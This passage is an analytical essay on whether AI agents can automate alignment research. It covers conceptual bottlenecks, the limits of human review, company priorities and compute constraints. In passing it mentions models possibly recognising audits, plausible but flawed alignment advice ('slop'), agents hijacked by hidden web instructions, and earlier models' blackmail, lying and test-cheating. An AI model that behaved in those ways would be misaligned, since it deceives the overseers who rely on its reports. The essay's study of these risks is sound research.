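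The commenter's explanation was that one of the measurements relied on a false assumption. The chemical may clear the gap between cells well before the cells have reabsorbed it, in which case timing the clearance would underestimate how long reabsorption takes. Having a thousand agents rerun the experiment would not reveal this fault and would only make the result look more secure. The commenter expected some published alignment experiments to have the same kind of fault, but did not know which. The automated audits of Claude are a plausible case, because a good score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise an audit.

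Carlsmith replied that this isn't conceptual research in his sense. Suspecting that the gap clears first took an insight, but biologists can test the idea once someone has suggested it. The commenter answered that this covers only half of the problem, because people can usually check a consideration that an AI reviewer says is missing, but they can't check its report that nothing is missing. The commenter had already seen language models go along with a flawed theory without mentioning its central confusion.

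Carlsmith thought this no worse for alignment than for other sciences, so companies that want AI to do biology or improve their own models will have to solve it anyway. The commenter roughly agreed, so both expect commercial pressure to produce AI systems with some conceptual skill, and they disagree mainly about whether current methods will do it. But the argument weakens the case for expecting a safe early stage in which agents without such skill produce many sound experiments. Alignment also differs from biology because an error that everyone misses, such as a wrong belief about how a superintelligence will behave, may not conflict with anything until the system is in use, whereas a wrong reabsorption time will eventually conflict with another laboratory result.

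### The client who can't judge the work

Even if AI systems could supply the missing ideas, people would still have to recognise them. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth compares the situation to a comic sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, and the expert can't make them see why this is impossible. Wentworth argues that the client's ignorance is the main limit on outsourcing any thinking the client couldn't do alone. The expert may deliver something that only looks right, or the two may misunderstand each other without realising it. A client who knows too little also can't pick a good expert, and one who can't see that the work has failed can't improve it by trial and error.

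In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model has only predicted what text usually follows such a question, and its answer has no bearing on the action's results. The example fits the models of 2023 better than today's, but Wentworth expected the real mistakes to be subtler. Having one model criticise another's proposals, with a human as judge, improves the models but leaves the human as ignorant as before. Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment to AI to become more expert in the hard parts of it first.

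A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, objected that this would rule out most white-collar work. No single person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet companies make both. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually works because the client could have done the job, or because the product is standardised enough for other experts to notice bad work. Another commenter pointed out that some novel jobs are also safe to hand over. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without knowing anything about rockets, because anyone can see whether the astronauts come back. Louis XV of France couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because there was no standard test at the time of whether a treatment worked. Fixing a known fault in a model is more like the moon landing, but aligning a superintelligence is more like the vaccine, at least for now, because there is no standard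 test of whether it has worked.

The researcher Steven Byrnes noticed that the argument applies to people as much as to AI. If humans can't recognise a good idea, then a plan for humans to solve alignment by themselves fails too. Wentworth answered that those who want to outsource have usually thought least about the problem, which is a complaint about the people rather than the method. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made the more basic objection that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who had fully solved alignment couldn't convince anybody. She thought careful, step-by-step outsourcing might achieve something, but worried that an AI trained to give clear and correct explanations where people can check them might not do so on alignment, where they can't.

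The field's record supports the worry more than Kosoy's principle. Yudkowsky has complained that people spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, even though both were honest and human. *Training AI to do alignment research* sums up the concern he and Wentworth share as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they don't know how to do the work, so an AI trained on their judgements will learn their mistakes. Grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much if the experts disagree this often.

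In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth describes what he considers the most likely path to disaster, which involves no scheming. An AI lab asks its best model how to align superintelligence, and the model produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance. The lab's alignment team has only dealt with weaker systems and sees nothing wrong. Someone may have the model criticise its own proposal, but it produces a reassuring argument with a fatal flaw, because arguments that persuade a few particular researchers are much easier to find than solutions. The lab then builds the superintelligence. Unlike the conduct of Mythos 5, this failure would leave no incident to investigate beforehand.

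In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI calls plans to use unaligned AIs to align superintelligence unsound, and says it can easily imagine the research taking several generations. It also doubts that a well-funded emergency programme run by people would work, because few experts can tell a workable proposal from a lethal one, and someone would have to identify those experts among many people with strong incentives to oversell. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve alignment, and that one surpassing humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that weaker systems could help people understand the inner workings of a network, but compare this to learning what goes on inside atoms, which is not a plan for a reactor that won't melt down.

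The dilemma depends on the assumption that the necessary ideas are beyond the best human researchers, with or without fast assistants of equal ability. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review of the book, questions how anyone could know this. According to the reviewer, the economist Robin Hanson once asked a few AI researchers with twenty years in the field how far it had come towards human-level AI in that time. They said 5–10% of the way, which suggested at least another century. The estimate may have been right for their own methods, but neural networks were about to bypass those methods. The reviewer thinks there is about a 75% chance that the basic ideas for safely reaching moderately superhuman AI already exist but the evidence to pick out the right ones is still missing.

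This is a fair reason to distrust MIRI's estimates, but the precedent is less encouraging than it looks. Neural networks won because they scored better than the alternatives on tests that everyone accepted. If there is a shortcut to alignment, alignment researchers may have no comparable way to tell it from a dead end.

### Testing ideas and finding them

In an appendix to his essay, Carlsmith answers the view that experiments can never provide the depth of understanding that superintelligence requires. He agrees that people, or at least the AI systems doing the work, will need deep understanding, but doubts that much of it can't be tested. Physicists could check Einstein's theory of relativity against observation, even though it was a huge conceptual advance. Engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors with little theory that they couldn't test, and Carlsmith suspects that ideas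 that predict nothing are less useful. Some alignment ideas have also become testable over time. When researchers first proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, they had no models good enough to test the idea properly, but now they do. He still expects people to need some untestable conceptual work on the way to superintelligence, but is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major advances of that kind.

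His reply is about testing ideas, whereas Soares's argument is about finding them, so both could be right. Einstein began working towards general relativity in 1907 and finished in 1915, and astronomers tested the theory during an eclipse in 1919. Knowing that a clean test was possible would not have let a thousand physicists divide those eight years of thinking between them.

Anthropic's researchers suggested a way round this after their experiment on training a strong model with a weak one. Human scientists can try only a few ideas, so they rely on taste to choose which are worth trying. Agents that make many varied attempts may not need it. This could work well where a reliable score identifies the good ideas. But suppose one idea in 10,000 is right and agents try 100,000. About ten will be right, and a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ideas will also let through roughly 1,000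 bad ones, so only about one accepted idea in a hundred will be good. Ten times as many attempts would yield 100 good ideas and 10,000 bad ones, which is the same proportion, and only a better judge would improve it.

Wentworth has described the same danger in terms of how much selection a search must apply. Turning a 50% chance of success into certainty takes one bit of selection, the equivalent of choosing correctly between two options, while turning a one-in-a-million chance into certainty takes about 20 bits. The more selection a search applies using an imperfect judge, the more often it finds answers that satisfy the judge without solving the problem. He concludes that people should first get as close to a solution as they can by themselves.

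### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics offers a direct test of whether AI can have ideas that experts have missed, and two results from 2026 show that it can. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A large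 number of attempts is therefore a poor explanation of that result.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid efficiently, but the proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Complexity theorists had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

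These results are strong evidence against the claim that a problem is beyond AI because people have long failed to solve it. They also weaken the argument from serial labour. The models reached the results far faster than a generation of mathematicians would have, whether through one long chain of thought or many short ones, so sequential work need not take decades when every step is thinking.

They have much less to do with Wentworth's client. In the comments on his 2023 post, Wentworth remarked that complexity theory assumes away the usual obstacles to outsourcing, because someone has always specified the problem formally. VP ≠ VNP is an example. Leslie Valiant defined the two classes in the 1970s, so everyone has since known exactly what a solution would have to establish. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Because Lean lets through practically no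 bad proofs, making more attempts has almost no downside.

Nobody has stated a theorem whose proof would show that an AI system is aligned. Carlsmith observes that the main contribution of formal alignment work is often the formalisation itself, the attempt to define an idea such as honesty or having an aim exactly. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition matches what people meant. An AI could propose a hundred definitions of an aim and prove theorems about each, but people would still have to choose a definition by thinking and arguing.

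Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but regard solutions as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Alignment researchers could probably manage with a theorem they only half understood, provided it was about the right thing. But they would need to understand it well enough to judge whether its assumptions hold for the system they are studying, which a proof checker can't do for them.

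## The case that time, staff and company priorities are the limit

Even if AI systems could supply the missing ideas and people could recognise them, the companies that run those systems might still get too little alignment research done in the time they have. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises the plan to automate alignment research on this ground. It argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are a bigger obstacle than a shortage of intelligence. The paper criticises what it calls the "big" version of the plan, which assumes that a lack of capable researchers is what holds alignment research back. On that assumption, which the paper calls a critical error, every gain in AI capability would raise both the danger and the supply of alignment research.

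A company that believes the big version can put off most of the work until its models improve, but one that believes there are structural barriers has to start removing them now.

### The critical period

Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from the big version that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. AI systems will probably become good at alignment research and capability research at about the same time, and dangerous systems could follow within months. Suppose, for example, that the field works at its human pace for five years, and AI labour then speeds it up twentyfold for the last six months before dangerous systems arrive. Those six months would produce ten years' worth of work at the human pace, or two-thirds of the total. Whether a twentyfold speedup is realistic depends on how much the research needs computing power as well as labour.

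People sometimes conclude that today's safety work hardly matters. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* acknowledges some logic in this view but suggests that it mostly reflects its proponents' lack of ideas. Very large estimates of AI labour still make the view tempting. In one scenario in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, a cautious coalition of developers could run the equivalent of 1.5 million researchers for 15 months. That would give each of the roughly 600 people who worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025 about 2,500 AI researchers to direct.

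The forecast's arithmetic also shows why preparation matters. If a company in the example needs two months to give its agents suitable problems, data and computing power, it loses a third of the critical period. That is more than three years of work at the human pace, compared with two months of work if the same delay happened today.

Carlsmith lists several practical ways automated alignment research could fail. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train an AI on and few experts to give it feedback. A company may also neglect the tedious work of fitting its models to the job. Even a company with an alignment MVP may give the research too little money, staff or leadership attention. He considers these failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy responses to them.

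### People to direct and check the work

Companies are already short of people to do alignment research. When Anthropic's researchers presented their experiment on training a strong model with a weak one, they wrote that they had far too few researchers to pursue all their exciting research directions. Working on well-specified problems left less time for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. Handing the well-specified problems to agents would free that time.

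Automation would also change which staff are scarce. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts research tasks by how easily AI can take them over. Africa expected AI to do nearly all technical execution, such as running a benchmark on a new model, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. Formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, is much harder to automate. Africa expected AI to make researchers perhaps twice as fast at it, with no large change within 18 months. Three of the five research agendas that Africa's team was working with still lacked the right precise questions.

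If this is right, a company with unlimited agents will still depend on a few senior researchers who can tell which experiments would reveal something about a threat. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying for people whose main job is to implement other people's ideas, and invest in people with good research judgement. A company can't train such people during a six-month critical period. Africa says the evidence for this forecast is thin because there are few good tests of how well AI systems formalise problems. The forecast's 18 months run until September 2027.

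There are also too few people to do review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have published about review. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, people read at most about one in a million.

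Companies have a strong reason to reduce human involvement further. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Once agents do most of the other work, the people who set directions and approve results determine the overall pace, so replacing them speeds up the work more than any earlier step in automation did.

Sufficiently capable AI may well remove these barriers too, by directing and checking the research itself. But the company would first need justified confidence in the AI that does the checking, and the staff who could establish that confidence are in short supply. A company in a hurry could skip this step without noticing any immediate loss.

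### Where companies put their labour

A company with enough research capacity may choose to use it for something other than alignment. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. If it will make sense to assign most human-level AI systems to alignment, it is hard to see why it doesn't make sense to assign most human researchers to it now. The simplest prediction is that companies will divide AI researchers as they divide human ones, with a small minority on safety.

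Competition could keep these limits in place. Companies say they have to advance capabilities to stay competitive, and the first to build a human-level AI researcher could still give this reason, because it will probably have a rival a few months behind it. Pistillo and colleagues note that the companies expect an early advantage to compound once models help build their successors, so slowing down at that point would seem to put them at a greater disadvantage than it does now.

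The companies can reasonably answer that today's models are not very dangerous. A company could sensibly spend little on alignment while the required standard is low and move resources to it when the standard rises, and current staffing doesn't rule this out. But a plan to change priorities when competition is most intense is hard to believe unless the company commits to it in advance.

People more hopeful about automation reply that the company may not need to change its priorities. If it keeps 5% of its resources on alignment, that 5% will provide more and better labour as its models improve, so the effort grows as the problem gets harder.

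This reply is partly right. Imagine a company with 100 researchers, five of them on alignment, that would need ten years to build a dangerous system at the human pace. It would do 50 person-years of alignment research in that time. If AI makes all its researchers 20 times as productive, the ten years shrink to six months, and the alignment team still does 50 person-years of work (5 × 20 × 0.5). Acceleration by itself doesn't change how prepared the company is. If 50 person-years would have been too few at the slow pace, they are still too few at the fast one. Any step that needs calendar time also has less of it.

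The reply also requires both kinds of research to speed up together. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, treats this as a key question because alignment may lack tasks where an agent can safely learn from the outcome. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario where AI speeds up capability research tenfold in 2030 but gives alignment research a large boost only in 2032. Even if alignment kept a constant share of the budget, capability research would make twenty years of progress at its earlier pace in those two years, while alignment research would make little more than two.

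One reason a company might keep its share at 5% is that misalignment is bad for business. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes it as a working assumption that people will solve alignment, but notes that alignment problems may hold back capability, since companies can't make good use of uncontrollable systems in research or products. Customers won't give an agent access to their email if hidden instructions on a web page can hijack it, so companies pay to fix that fault.

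This motive covers only misalignment that visibly gets in the way. A coding assistant that cheats on tests annoys its users, but one that gives plausible but flawed advice about aligning its successor, the "slop" that Wentworth fears, bothers nobody until the successor is in use. A company that pays for alignment only when misalignment hampers a product would therefore fix known faults and spend little on open-ended research into faults that haven't appeared. The improvements Leike describes in Anthropic's 2025 models concerned blackmail, lying and cheating, which testers had already seen. This fits the commercial account but doesn't prove it.

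### What companies have promised and done

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known test of a commitment made in advance. In July 2023 the company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the original amount is then only 1.25% of the total. Even a company that kept such a promise in full could give alignment a tiny share of its resources when the research became most urgent.

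By most accounts OpenAI didn't keep the promise. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The team broke up within a year of its launch. This is only one company's record, and AI systems could do little research by themselves then, so OpenAI may have had less use for the computing power than it would today. But it shows how easily a company can abandon a pledge that no outsider enforces.

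The public evidence on present spending is patchy. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to development and internal use rather than to paying customers. The accounts don't show how much of that went to safety. Gan's own model assumes a hypothetical developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

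In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Research takes 55% of the computing power in Gan's scenario, so a third of that would be about 18% of the total, more than three times the assumed safety share. Any such share would be hard to enforce because some safety research also advances capability, and a company could relabel capability research as safety research.

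Alignment research also has few staff. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older source, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. It counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. The field has grown since, but Transformer still describes safety as a small fraction of AI research.

Companies also need safety staff who can raise problems, and a dispute at OpenAI has put in doubt whether they can. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests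 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right about the conduct. Either way, OpenAI lost three experienced people from a small field. If the researchers are right, the harm is greater, because their remaining colleagues will be slower to report bad work by an automated researcher.

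### How fast the window may close

AI systems are taking over research quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be generous or inconsistent. The estimate also covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't show whether alignment work is keeping pace with the rest.

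Even if the two figures are accurate, they support very different forecasts. If Claude's share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% around February 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. On such a curve, the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by a constant factor every six months. They rose about 35-fold between February and August, from about 0.01 to about 0.35. Another 35-fold rise would take them to about 12, so Claude would lead about 92% of the work by February 2027. This is likely too fast, since the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to automate, but two data points can't rule it out.

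Other figures support this. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Pistillo and colleagues say the leading developers expect to complete what they call Handoff, the point where agents build their successors without human direction or approval, between 2027 and 2028. AI's effect on model improvement has been smaller so far. METR thinks internal AI systems have probably helped Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

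A shortage of training data could leave more time for alignment research. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, people who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI systems will first automate their own software research, then generate the data and practice environments to train their successors, and transform the world within a year. Generating data this way works best in areas like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Good data may be much harder to produce elsewhere. Alignment research is one of the areas that lack it, so the same shortage might also slow automated alignment research.

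### Buying time

Capability restraint is a more deliberate way to lengthen the window. Carlsmith thinks restraint matters even if automated research works, because it gives the agents time to do enough research. Automation also makes restraint more valuable. If AI has sped up alignment research twentyfold, an extra month is worth 20 months at the human pace.

Dario Amodei has argued that slowing capability gains could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists four ways to slow down. A developer could pause capability work and use all its computing power for customers, or reserve minimum shares of that power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could be required to do its AI research with models nine months behind its best. Or outside assessors could cap each company's risk of causing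 an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculated what such a cap would require, using the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. At full speed, going from an AI that automates all software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Without further safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap, so meeting the cap would mean halving that risk nearly six times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take at least 17 months. Gan allows 12 months of delay in total, assuming a rival would need about a year to catch up.

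The policy that Gan studies most closely is to learn first and develop later. The developer stops capability research for some months and puts everything into safety. Its stock of chips quadruples in a year, so after a year's wait it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety. One version of this plan brings the chance of catastrophe down to 8%, but customers would get nothing for the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, another version needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would otherwise get over five years.

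No company would adopt the stricter version voluntarily, and the numbers depend heavily on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan's baseline scenario also leaves out automated alignment research, because better models speed up capability research tenfold while the yield of safety research stays constant. If automation did raise the yield, a shorter delay would be enough. Knowledge gained early reduces the risk of every later step, so a developer would still have a reason not to save its pause for the end, when the agents are most capable.

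For restraint to spread beyond one company, companies and governments need ways to check on one another. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research describes some progress. Naci Cankaya showed that an auditor who knows how a developer has arranged its hardware and software can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, so the auditor can check whether chips did the work their owner declared. Robi Rahman found a serious gap in rules that rely on spotting large data centres, because a developer could spread training over many small sites and exceed the highest threshold in current regulation with less than $4 billion of hardware. Peter Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release models that can automate AI research.

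In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Support for such measures is growing but still low. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. By then, the developers expect their agents to be building new models on their own.

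## How much faster research can go when labour is cheap and compute is not

The twentyfold speed-up in the previous section's examples was an assumption. The real figure depends on how much of the research still needs people and how much consists of experiments, which need computing power (compute). AI labour is becoming cheap, but the chips that run experiments remain scarce.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which set the limit in Soares's example of research that people can't fully divide, applies equally when agents can't take over part of a job. Suppose a project takes people one unit of time. Agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, so that share now takes p/s. People do the rest at their old pace, which takes 1 − p. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

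S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents take over 90% of the work and are 10 times as fast as people, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. Agents 100 times as fast as people raise this to 9.2, and agents 1,000 times as fast raise it to 9.9. Even if agents did their share instantly, the speed-up would be 1/0.1, or 10, because people would still take just as long to do the remaining 10%.

In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike hoped that automated researchers would do thousands of years' worth of work every week. A thousand years a week is 52,000 times the human pace, but Leike was describing the amount of labour rather than the rate of progress. For progress to go that fast, people could do no more than 1/52,000 of the work, or a little over two minutes per working year of research.

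The law also applies to the 26% of AI research and development that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026. If that work took no time, research and development as a whole would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true gain may be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74%. If Claude's share reached 92%, as the S-shaped curve in the previous section projects by February 2027, the same calculation would give a speedup of 12.5 times.

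Amdahl's law is too strict in assuming that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. A research team can often make up for slightly less careful planning by running many more small experiments. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks can partly substitute for one another, and people move to the tasks that AI can't do. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the maximum speed-up is Amdahl's 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks automated. With moderate substitution, the maximum is the square of that, so automating 90% of tasks allows a speed-up of up to 100 times.

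### What AI does for researchers now

Measurements of today's tools also show that speeding up some tasks speeds up the whole job by less. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January, and estimated that the tool made their assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The analyst thinks the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. By Amdahl's law, someone who uses a tool to do 54% of their work 13 times as fast finishes the whole job only about twice as fast.

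Between February and April, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR considers value the better measure, because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

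These answers are probably too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. A field trial that METR (2026) reported in February has the opposite bias. Many developers wouldn't join if it meant doing half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30–50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that gain the most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound.

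Anthropic staff estimated their own gain at about four times in a survey the company published in April. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers this very likely an overestimate. None of these studies singles out alignment researchers, but a gain of 1.5 to 2 times, far below 20, seems a reasonable guess for technical research in general.

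### Labour and compute together

In Amdahl's law, the part that agents can't speed up always takes the same time. In AI research, much of that part is running experiments, and a team with more chips gets through them sooner. Economists describe such mixtures with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one, with labour L and compute K as inputs and research output Y, is

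Y = (a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

L, K and Y all start at 1, so Y = 10 means research goes ten times as fast as it did at the start. The labour weight a lies between 0 and 1. At the start, 1% more labour raises output by about a%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. At σ = 1 or more, labour alone can raise output without limit. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour alone helps less and less, and output approaches a ceiling.

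Suppose agents give a company 100 times as much labour while its compute stays the same, so L = 100 and K = 1. At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(a/L + (1 − a)/K). With a = 0.5, output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 2.0 times what it was. With a = 0.9, it is 1/(0.009 + 0.1), or 9.2 times. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), and output is 10 times what it was with a = 0.5 and 63 times with a = 0.9.

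Amdahl's law also gave 9.2 for agents that take over 90% of the work and do it 100 times as fast. When K = 1 and σ = 0.5, the two formulas are the same, with a in place of p and L in place of s, so they have the same ceilings. Output can at most double when a is 0.5 and at most rise tenfold when a is 0.9, however many agents the company runs.

If a company spends its research budget to best effect, a equals labour's share of that spending, so its accounts give a rough estimate of a. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only 1.5 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share of research and development spending across the American economy at about 70%, and with that value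 the same increase in labour would raise output 3.3 times.

The example leaves out the compute needed to run the AI agents. If running them takes half the compute previously used for experiments, K falls to 0.5. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, output is then 1/(0.005 + 1), almost the same as before the agents were introduced. With a = 0.9, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 4.8. Agents already use a noticeable amount of compute. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day to run them. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

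### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Some forecasts imply much more than a hundredfold increase in labour. The scenario of 1.5 million AI researchers mentioned earlier comes from a calculation by Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He considered a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, and asked how many copies the same chips could run after training. He assumed that 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of the model's output did as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's time. On that assumption, the chips could run about 15,000 AI researchers, each doing 15 months of work per calendar month because it would think five times as fast as a person and work around the clock. With 1,000 times the training compute and a shorter training run, the number of researchers rises to 1.5 million.

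Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens per second. If the true figure were 1,000, there would be a tenth as many researchers. A newer estimate suggests he was not far off. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. That implies about 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Finnveden's assumption works out at 2.9 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which would give about 3.5 million researchers, within that range.

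Both estimates assume that an expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than the systems the estimates start from, and that every available chip is used to run AI researchers. OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers only if it stopped serving customers.

Such numbers matter less in the production function than they seem to. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, increasing labour from 100 times to a million times raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. With σ = 1, the same increase would raise it from 63 to about 250,000, which is not credible. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, as Soares argued, and no formula with a single number for labour can account for that.

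Extra compute would help much more at that point. If K doubles while L stays at 100, the speed-up at σ = 0.5 rises from 2.0 to 3.9 with a = 0.5, and from 9.2 to 16.9 with a = 0.9. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts growth in the total stock at about 3.3-fold a year. The capacity to run agents is growing faster still, which Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) attributes largely to newer chips. A company can expect the labour its chips supply to keep growing faster than the compute it has for experiments.

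### How easily labour replaces compute

The results depend heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate it. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between people and chips from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. This change should lead a company to buy far more compute per employee if chips easily replace people, but to keep the ratio about the same if research needs the two in fixed proportions. They found that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. This puts σ at about 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily.

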